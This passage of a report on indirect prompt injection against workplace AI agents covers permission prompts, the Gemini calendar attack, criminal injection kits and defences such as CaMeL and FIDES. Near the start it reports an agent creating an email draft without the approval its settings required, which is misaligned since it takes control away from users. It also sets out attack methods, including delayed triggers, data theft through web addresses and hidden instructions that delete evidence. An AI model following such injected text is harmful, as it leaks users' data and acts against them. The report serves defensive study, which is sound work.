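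Some products also asked less often than their settings suggested. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. When set to "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked before every action covered by a permission setting. They found no such settings for its agent mode, which works in a remote browser and opened Gmail freely.

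### "Invitation Is All You Need": a thank-you that opened the windows

A confirmation step is supposed to establish what the user wants, but an agent may infer this from the conversation instead. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) showed how an attacker can exploit that inference. The researchers used only their own accounts to attack three consumer products built on Google's Gemini model: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. But the attacks came in through Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs, which many companies also use.

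The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, a calendar agent fetched the list and passed it to a coordinating model. Google had prevented the calendar agent from starting other agents, such as the one that controls home appliances, and from sharing its own context. But the coordinating model still received the list, including the title with the attacker's instructions.

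The meeting title contained an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user typed an ordinary word, such as "thanks", before acting. After Gemini listed the meetings and the user thanked it, Gemini switched on the boiler or opened the windows.

Brodt and colleagues describe this delay as a way around a defence that locks the agent's plan before the agent reads outside text. The user's next message starts a new plan while the injected text is still in the context. Anyone checking the record would see a user message followed by an assistant action. A rule that the agent may act only in response to its user would not have stopped the attack.

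Nassi and colleagues used the same delay to steal data. One invitation made Gemini put the titles of the day's meetings into a web address at the top of its answer. A second invitation made Gemini open that address once the user said thanks, which sent six titles to the researchers' server. An emailed version leaked the subject line of another message. These thefts worked only on Android phones, where Gemini could launch other apps. Gemini could also start a Zoom call and stream video of the user.

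The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, some of which only produced insults or unwanted investment tips, and rated ten of them high risk or worse. They call the attacks "1/2-click" because the victim has to do something, but only what people already do several times a day.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them working on the live products. Google also said that, before the researchers published, it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text.

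Some of the paper's proposals would have stopped the thank-you attack and others would not. One is to ask the user before each further tool when an agent uses several in a single turn. This would probably not have stopped the attack, because Gemini read the calendar in one turn and switched on the boiler in the next. Another is to ask before any action that depends on outside data, which would work if the product kept a record that outside text had entered the conversation earlier. A third is to compare what the agent does with and without the outside text, and to ask only if the two differ. The user would have been asked in this case, because the boiler would have come on only with the invitation present. The researchers estimate that their proposals together would make such attacks unlikely, but they based this on their own scoring and didn't test it.

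A confirmation prompt would probably have stopped the windows from being opened, since few people would expect saying thank you to open them. It might have helped less with a request to open a web page after a list of meetings, which is less obviously wrong.

### How carefully do people read the requests?

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents have been asking for permission the longest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

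Anthropic's experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue.

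Many users skip confirmation steps. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that doesn't ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

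Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

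Their answers about kinds of access matter more for data theft. Of the 107 respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 98.1% said they are more willing to grant read-only access. That makes sense if the worry is damage to a project, but an agent can steal the contents of a mailbox without changing anything in it, so a read request that people approve with little scrutiny may be the only warning they get.

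People outside the software industry did better in one experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. It probably helped that there were only 18 requests and that each stated in plain words what the agent would do, including any data, recipient or amount involved, though the tasks differ too much from Anthropic's to be sure. The experiment also had no attacker trying to make the agent's actions look reasonable.

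Even then, 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require. Another 35 participants first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved more of the unrequested actions than participants who had set no rules. Of the 23 asked about private messages, 17 said yes. Participants in every group felt in control, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well the questions protected them.

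### What the vendors ask about now

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, still a preview product in its documentation, follows the usual pattern of asking before it sends an email, posts in Teams or schedules a meeting, according to Microsoft's *Application card*. Microsoft's user guide adds that the request often includes a preview of the message, and a risk label if the action is medium or high risk. The user can choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation, or approve several waiting actions with one button. The guide doesn't list searches of company data among the actions that need approval, and says that some background work, such as running scripts, doesn't appear as separate steps. In May 2026, however, Cowork could email its own user without approval.

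OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. If reading is allowed, ChatGPT can search a connected mailbox without asking. Actions that may need review include sending messages, changing files or sharing settings, making purchases, and sharing sensitive personal information. Members of company workspaces can't permanently approve an action from the request itself, and what they see may depend on their company's policy. Workspace Agents, the product hit by AgentForger, have separate settings. The page doesn't cover images in an answer or web pages ChatGPT opens.

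Google lists a "user confirmation framework" among five defences for Gemini. It also lets administrators of Workspace Studio, where companies build automated flows, require approval before a flow sends data outside the organisation, as Quinney (2026) explains in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*. The flow's owner receives the request on a page that collects such approvals. This rule comes closest to the third of the four points, because it depends on where the data is going, regardless of which tool the flow uses. The rule is optional, so a company has to know about it and turn it on.

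Anthropic now relies less on users to approve actions. Its browser extension offers manual approval, automatic review or no approval, and automatic review is the default in the Cowork side panel. In October 2026 the company announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

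### A question worth answering

A few confirmations take little time. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. That time is well spent on actions that are rare and easy to recognise. The victim of AgentForger would probably have refused to publish the new agent if asked. In SalesBleed, someone could have stopped the phishing message before Agentforce posted it to Slack, and Salesforce now requires approval for that step.

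Confirmation becomes less worthwhile as the number of requests grows. A product that asked about every search, page and image would produce dozens of requests a day, and Anthropic's testers had nearly stopped refusing after that many. An agent that works at night can wait until morning for approval, as a Workspace Studio flow does, but then the company loses some of the time it hoped to save, and the owner may find a long list of requests and approve them all.

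The wording matters as well. In the GitHub attack, a request to create a proposed code change would have looked routine to a programmer who makes several a day. A more useful one might read:

> Publish this on a public page? The text includes your salary and your plan to move to South America, both taken from your private repositories. You asked me to look at open issues, and someone outside your team requested this information in one of them. Other people can copy the text as soon as it is public.

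The two buttons would be "Don't publish", the default, and "Publish". Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user meant, and show whether an action can be undone.

Software can supply most of this without trusting the model's account, which the attacker may have influenced. GitHub records which repositories are private and who wrote each issue, and the connector can record what the agent read before it proposed the change. Proving that the issue caused the request is harder, but the notice could just show that the agent had read an outsider's text first. The product could then ask for confirmation only when an agent that has read such text is about to move private material somewhere public, which would happen rarely enough that most programmers would read the question.

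## How much real harm is documented, and how have vendors responded?

None of the workplace attacks described so far has a publicly confirmed victim. Researchers carried them out on their own accounts or on copies of real systems, reported them to the vendors and published the results. These demonstrations are good evidence that the attacks can work, but not of how often criminals use them. Security companies have also found a fair amount of attack text circulated by strangers, most of it crude, which is better evidence of use. Confirmed thefts from organisations would be stronger evidence still, but confirmed cases involving a workplace agent are much harder to find.

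### What "no known exploitation" rests on

For six of the cases, someone has made an explicit statement about real use.

| Attack | Statement | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No customers affected | Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Not exploited | Microsoft |
| ReLeak | No known victims | Cato, and perhaps Microsoft |
| CoSnitch | No sign of exploitation | Varonis |
| AgentForger | No known abuse | TechRadar |
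| SalesBleed | No public evidence of exploitation | 三村 |

Microsoft's statements carry the most weight because the company runs Copilot and holds its activity records. But its public record of SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), only gives "No" under "exploited" and doesn't explain what the company checked. Varonis and Cato can see much less than Microsoft. The reports on most of the other cases name no victim.

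Among the reports on these cases, only the OECD's ambiguous entry on Agentforce and Copilot Studio suggests that a real attack took place. A breach reported in Spain in September 2026 was different because the attacker used their own AI agent rather than hijacking an assistant that the victim used for work. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes how the agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and got access to personal data.

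### Attack text on live websites

In April 2026, Google published a study that searched the public web for injected text. It used Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion pages a month. Software first searched for familiar injection phrases, Gemini then classified each passage by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles that quoted injected text to explain it.

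The genuine injections included jokes, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, and attempts to make assistants recommend a business or to keep agents away. Only a few tried to steal data, and those were unsophisticated. Google saw no significant use of the exfiltration techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of pages, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands.

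Google points out that the archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login. The archive also doesn't contain email, shared documents or sales enquiries, which is a larger gap for workplace agents because these carried most of the attacks on them. A search for familiar phrases would also probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was worded for a human reader.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published similar evidence in the same week as Google. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* had reported injected text on live pages in March. One of its examples, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, was a scam page with text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews ads to approve it.

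By July, attackers were also trying to take money from agents directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, attackers used a fake documentation page to tell programming agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a key that would supposedly fix an error. In the other, they imitated the site of the cryptocurrency service DeBank and told agents to treat the copy as genuine. The attackers hid these instructions from human readers and pushed both sites up the search results.

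Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models, and four made the payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they had no genuine site to compare it with. The campaigns were real, but the payments that Mascellino reports took place in Zscaler's tests. Neither campaign targeted company data. Like the marketing links that Microsoft found in email, they show that people outside research labs use injected text for profit.

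### Injection tools for sale

The evidence closest to the workplace attacks comes from closed criminal forums. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found people there advertising injected-text generators for about $150 a month and up. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates the findings to July 2026.

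The samples resemble published research. One email asks for financial data and contains further instructions in white text on a white background. A PDF looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but includes an instruction to send out spreadsheets. A calendar tool hides instructions in a meeting agenda for the agent to upload data and then delete the instructions, which would remove the best evidence of the attack. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before anyone has accepted it.

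An advertisement shows that somebody expects to find buyers, even if the product doesn't work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the instruction in the PDF, because of where it sits in the file. The company hasn't seen criminals use hidden-text emails regularly or on a large scale, and says that most reporting on injection still comes from research. It guesses that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because tricking people still works so well. If that is right, attacks on agents could become more common without any new technical discovery, because agents become more useful targets or people become harder to fool.

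### Thirty-six cases in seven stages

The most systematic collection of cases is the January 2026 review by Brodt and colleagues, which covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a form of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapted from a model that security teams use for conventional break-ins, though an attack can skip or combine stages.

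| Stage | What happens | Cases with this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it should refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what data and tools are available | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions later | 2 |
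| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data or causes other harm | 36 |

Attacks seem to involve more stages over time. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case had more than five. The abstract gives the total with four or more stages as "at least twenty-one", which is compatible with the 22 counted here, while the introduction gives "at least fifteen", the number for the latest period alone.

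These totals depend heavily on what counts as persistence. Brodt and colleagues include hostile text that stays in a mailbox or database where retrieval can find it again. If persistence meant only a lasting change to the agent or the user's session, five attacks would drop from four stages to three: the Slack AI theft, Rehberger's 2024 attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack. The total would then be 17. The hostile web page in the 2023 attack on Bing Chat could also have stayed online for later searches, but the review doesn't count it as persistent. Part of the apparent growth may therefore come from how the stages are defined.

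The review also can't show how common these attacks are. It counts each technique once, regardless of how many people used it, if any, and it has no figures for failed attempts or for the number of agents in use. It describes the cases as "prominent", and a long, inventive attack is more likely to become prominent than a simple one that repeats an old trick. The number of cases per year also rises when more researchers study the subject. The increase from three cases in 2023 to 21 recent ones therefore doesn't mean that the danger to a typical company grew sevenfold.

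Few of the 36 cases concern company data. The review classes eight as attacks on enterprise tools, though one of these, Reprompt, affected Copilot's consumer version. Brodt and colleagues call the Freysa case of November 2024 the first real-world financial impact. In that case, someone got $47,000 out of an AI-controlled cryptocurrency wallet, partly by posing as an administrator. That person wrote to the agent directly, so this was not indirect prompt injection, and no workplace was involved.

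### Why a real theft could stay hidden

Most of the cases in this report come from companies that sell security products or advice. These companies have a commercial reason to publish successful attacks and little reason to publish failed ones, so the public record probably makes agents look easier to attack than they are. The evidence that the flaws themselves are real is stronger, because vendors fixed most of them and Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent for OpenAI.

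Vendors, by contrast, have an interest in reporting that nobody was harmed. They also hold most of the records that could prove otherwise, so customers usually can't check their claims.

Even with the records, an investigation can be difficult. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (November 2026), Cai, Kim and Liu work through an example in which a user complains that GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, produced a wrong report. The log lists the agent's plan, the web pages it read and its requests to the model. An analyst could use the log to rule out a simple model error and manipulated web pages, leaving the agent's document collection as the likely source.

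The log didn't record which piece of code had brought the bad document in. After the analyst ruled out the irrelevant parts of the program, 1,518 possible entry points remained, and checking them by hand would take hours. Developers often don't record such details because they haven't anticipated this kind of attack. Some turn off full logging because it slows the program down or raises privacy concerns.

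Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that found the correct entry point in all eight incidents they tried, across five applications. Origin needs the program's source code, which a company that rents Copilot or ChatGPT doesn't have. Its scope is also limited to agents whose sequence of steps a programmer has fixed in advance, while several of the cases here involve agents in which the model chooses the next step.

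The investigation in the example also started because the user saw that the report was wrong and complained. An employee whose Copilot leaked data through EchoLeak could have received a good answer and had no reason to complain. When an attack plants text in an agent's memory, the theft can happen in a later session, so the log of that session alone may not show where the instruction came from.

The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence against a few careful thefts but stronger evidence against a mass campaign. An attacker who sent hostile emails to thousands of companies would leave copies in many mailboxes, where mail filters or employees could find them. Stolen data also often comes to light when criminals try to sell it or demand a ransom.

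### Months from report to repair

Researchers usually tell a vendor about a flaw privately and wait for a fix before publishing. In the meantime, customers are exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw. The wait has ranged from four days to about eight months.

| Attack | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForger (OpenAI) | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days |
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | August 2024 | About a week |
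| ReLeak, code sandbox (Microsoft) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 6 weeks |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| SalesBleed, data theft (Salesforce) | 1 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 11 weeks |
| ZombieAgent (OpenAI) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Nearly 12 weeks |
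| ReLeak, files and images (Microsoft) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 and 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| Invisible text in a link (Microsoft) | 10 February 2024 | By 2 July 2024 | Under 5 months |
| Reprompt (Microsoft) | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| GeminiJack (Google) | June 2025 | By December 2025 | Up to 6 months |
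| CoSnitch (Microsoft) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

The starting date for Reprompt comes from The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. In the table, the time for the 2024 Copilot attack starts from Rehberger's complete demonstration, not his first report.

Microsoft's repairs mostly took longer than OpenAI's, though the comparison is rough because the flaws differed and the sample is small. OpenAI could stop AgentForger by removing one parameter from a web address, while the ReLeak fixes involved several Microsoft services. The time Microsoft took to fix CoSnitch is harder to excuse because the one-click route also depended on a parameter in a web address, although Varonis had reported two other flaws alongside it.

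These products run on the vendors' servers, so a fix usually protects every customer at once. With ordinary software, a company can remain exposed for months because it hasn't installed an update. With these products, the delay depends almost entirely on the vendor, and most customers don't learn about a flaw until the vendor has fixed it.

The table leaves out flaws with no confirmed fix, such as the one PromptArmor found in Rovo. It also leaves out Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, which were still open in August 2026, more than six months after the first reports.

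### SearchLeak: critical, high or medium?

SearchLeak received three different severity ratings, though such ratings are meant to help companies decide which flaws to deal with first. Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026).

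CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a tracking site's page with the same title as Microsoft's, includes a change log that lists Microsoft's assessment on 4 June and another on 8 June. Both describe an attack over the internet that needs no account and exposes confidential data without changing or disabling anything. They differ only on user interaction, which is marked as required in Microsoft's assessment and as not required in the later one. This explains the whole difference between Microsoft's score of 6.5 and the later score of 7.5.

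Microsoft has the better case, since nothing happens until the employee opens the link. The Next Web says there is no disagreement and that the US database also shows 6.5, but the change log supports The Hacker News. The database entry may display Microsoft's score alongside its own, which would explain why the two outlets read it differently.

The dispute made little practical difference, because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and customers had nothing to install. It matters more when people use the numbers to compare attacks. Varonis cites the "max severity rating of critical" in its report on SearchLeak, which gives a very different impression from the 6.5 alone. Neither SearchLeak nor EchoLeak has a known victim, and EchoLeak's 9.3 doesn't mean it did more harm, because a CVSS base score doesn't measure how many people use a product or how likely an attack is.

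### When the vendor says it is not a flaw

Vendors have sometimes dismissed a finding and then changed their minds. Microsoft did so after Rehberger showed it a complete attack, and Slack did so after PromptArmor published its finding.

In February 2026, LayerX published findings showing that text in a calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's commands after the user asked it to deal with their calendar. The attack involved Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop app to services and to programs on the user's computer. Some extensions can run commands with the user's own level of access, and an attacker who can run commands on a computer can usually take its files as well. Anthropic did not change its position on the extensions when LayerX published the findings.

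Anthropic declined to fix this, saying it fell outside the product's threat model, the set of attacks the product is designed to withstand. It argued that users install the extensions themselves and decide what each one may do. LayerX objected that Claude chooses how to combine the extensions, so text from a low-risk source such as a calendar can reach a tool that runs commands, and nothing in the product prevents this.

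Anthropic's argument works best for a programmer who installs a command tool knowing what it can do. It works less well for a user who lets Claude read a calendar and separately lets it run commands, because that user hasn't agreed to let anyone who can send a meeting invitation run commands too. After Zenity's attack through Jira, Cursor's developers had likewise left users to judge which sources to connect.

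## Which defences stop the pattern, and at what cost?

Most of the repairs described so far closed only one route for the data, so attackers could look for another. Among broader defences, classifiers, markers and training make the model less likely to follow injected text. They disrupt ordinary work little, but they succeed only some of the time. Designs that limit what the agent can do after the model has followed injected text can rule out certain thefts altogether, but they also prevent a good deal of ordinary work.

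### Making the model harder to fool

A classifier like the one in Copilot is meant to catch injected text before it reaches the main model. Another method leaves the text in but makes its origin clearer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions: spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. Developers can also train a model on example attacks so that it learns to stay with the user's task.

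Reddy and Gujral think marking outside email could have blocked EchoLeak. They propose wrapping it in tags and telling Copilot never to follow commands inside them. They call this a hard separation, but it works only if the model respects the tags, and Ye and colleagues found that models often don't.

These methods can be added to an existing product and barely affect its work. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports 576 attacks on an agent doing simulated banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time without a defence and 1.9% of the time with stricter instructions in the prompt. The agent completed about as many tasks with these instructions as without them.

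Published attack success rates for newer models vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat took its figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Digital Applied (2026) did the same for Claude Fable 5 in June. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a fixed set of 949 attacks on each model, without letting the attacker adapt.

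| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| The same | 10 | 33.6% |
| The same | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
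| Claude Fable 5, simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks | Fixed set | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5, the same tasks | Fixed set | 0% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but the results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, so training seems to be helping. A zero on a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that the model may not be immune to stronger ones. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted the standard attacks that Chang and colleagues tried, but not all of their reworked ones.

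### What a 1% success rate means

If each hostile email independently has a 1% chance of fooling an agent, the chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who sends 100 emails therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough to steal a password.

Real attempts aren't independent. If attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent, the 4.7% success rate for one attempt would have grown to about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed at a hard one will probably fail again. In an extreme case, one company in 100 might be vulnerable to every attempt and the other 99 to none. The average success rate would still be 1%, but an attacker would gain nothing by sending one company 100 emails instead of one.

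An attacker who learns from each failure, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak, can also do better than the simple calculation predicts, so what the attacker learns matters more than the number of attempts.

### When the attacker adapts

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from misusing a model, not to stop injected text.

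Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching held standard attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against a model trained to resist injection from 2% to 96%. Three classifiers failed against more than 90% of attacks, and a fourth failed against 71%. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who together solved every problem in a selected set where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

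The automated attacker had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a classifier, could see its score for how suspicious each attempt looked. An outsider may lack that computing power, and someone who emails a stranger's Copilot doesn't see a score. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on their own account, as Zenity Labs did with Comet. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injected text found on live websites has been unsophisticated.

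Later tests have used more persistent attackers. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), one AI system tried to persuade another to reveal secrets from its instructions. Five separate defences, including input checks and markers, each had a serious leak within 277 rounds of ten attacks. Layering several of them allowed only minor leaks in 5,000 attacks.

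Only an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions, stopped all 15,000 attacks in their test. But the researchers also detected leaks by searching for the secrets as written, so an encoded secret could have passed the filter without being counted. ShadowLeak's encoding and ZombieAgent's letter-by-letter method would both get past a search for exact text. The filter also had a short list of things to protect, whereas a company can't list every sentence in its mail. The company behind the study, Swept AI, sells tools for checking such defences.

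Gray Swan ran a public contest in which an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Having to hide the attack makes this rate more relevant to theft, since a victim who sees an attack has a chance to react. The paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes.

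Developers now use adaptive attackers in training as well. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses so that OpenAI can fix them before release. OpenAI says that the usual tests now reveal few weaknesses in its latest models. This direction is promising because Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that only training against newly generated attacks had made image-recognition models meaningfully resistant. But some attacks still work on recent models. PromptArmor claims that the attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long workplace tasks, are the only ones known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

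### Writing the plan before reading

A company that expects some injected text to get through can limit what that text can change. One way is to have the agent write its plan before it reads anything from outside. If an employee asks the agent to send her manager a summary of the week's email on project X, the agent plans to search the mail, summarise the results and send the summary to the manager. It then carries out those steps without adding any.

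A hostile email can't make this agent search for passwords or write to a stranger, because neither action is in the plan. It can still distort the summary, and EchoLeak required only a distorted answer. The plan also covers only one request, and the attack on Gemini was written to take effect in a later one, when the user said thanks.

The main drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by whether one fixed series of steps would always work. A fixed series wasn't enough for 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. For example, a banking agent asked to pay a bill has to read the bill first.

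Another test used an agent whose model never saw the results of its tool calls and could only pass them from one tool to the next. No genuine attack succeeded. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the agent completed 46.5% of them, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary agent using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many of the lost tasks needed only a summary, which the agent couldn't write because its model couldn't see the text.

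### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, builds on a design by Willison and restores some of that ability by using two models. The planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes the plan as a short computer program. Ordinary software runs the program and stores each result without showing it to the planning model. A second model handles steps that require reading, such as summarising an email. It has no tools, so an email that fools it can't make it send anything.

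An attacker who fools the second model can still change the data that a permitted step uses, for example by making the model return the wrong recipient's address. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the record lists where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against the company's rules and allows or refuses the call. Like Hardy's capabilities, the records let a program check whose authority applies to each piece of data.

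CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program, though the text may influence which of several prepared branches the program takes. Protection against misdirected data depends on how good the company's rules are. If the company sets none, an approved step can still send private data to the wrong person.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 18 of 48 tasks with its rules turned on, because the rules made many tasks impossible. The last two papers present rival systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to its test setup, so their results may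 understate what CaMeL can do.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any company rules on 112 multi-step professional tasks. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models probably write better plans without access to the data. Developers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's results, because the planning model writes code to handle results it never receives.

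The same researchers found that CaMeL can fail when several agents work together, even if every agent runs it. In their test, the user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outsider. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and sent the email as well as the Slack message.

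The fix was to pass instructions and data between agents separately, after which none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. This lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Microsoft researchers designed FIDES, which labels data but lets the planning model see trusted results as it works. Each piece of data gets one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ana and Ben can read one document, and Ben and Carla can read another, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

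FIDES hides a result from the planning model only if showing it would make the model's context less trusted or more secret. As in CaMeL, a separate model without tools can read the hidden text. A developer can limit that model's reply to yes or no, for instance when the agent needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request. The email can then influence the plan only through that answer, which is too short to contain a hidden instruction.

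Software checks two rules before a tool call, and the wording of an email cannot make it skip them. The first rule allows an action with consequences only if trusted information led to it. The second allows data to be sent only if everyone who could receive it is permitted to read it.

Costa and colleagues prove that this approach can stop secret data from being copied directly to a forbidden place. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker could infer from the agent's choice of actions. ZombieAgent leaked words this way, so FIDES would have to stop it with the first rule, by treating opening a web page as an action with consequences.

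In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules turned off, and none against FIDES with its rules on. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

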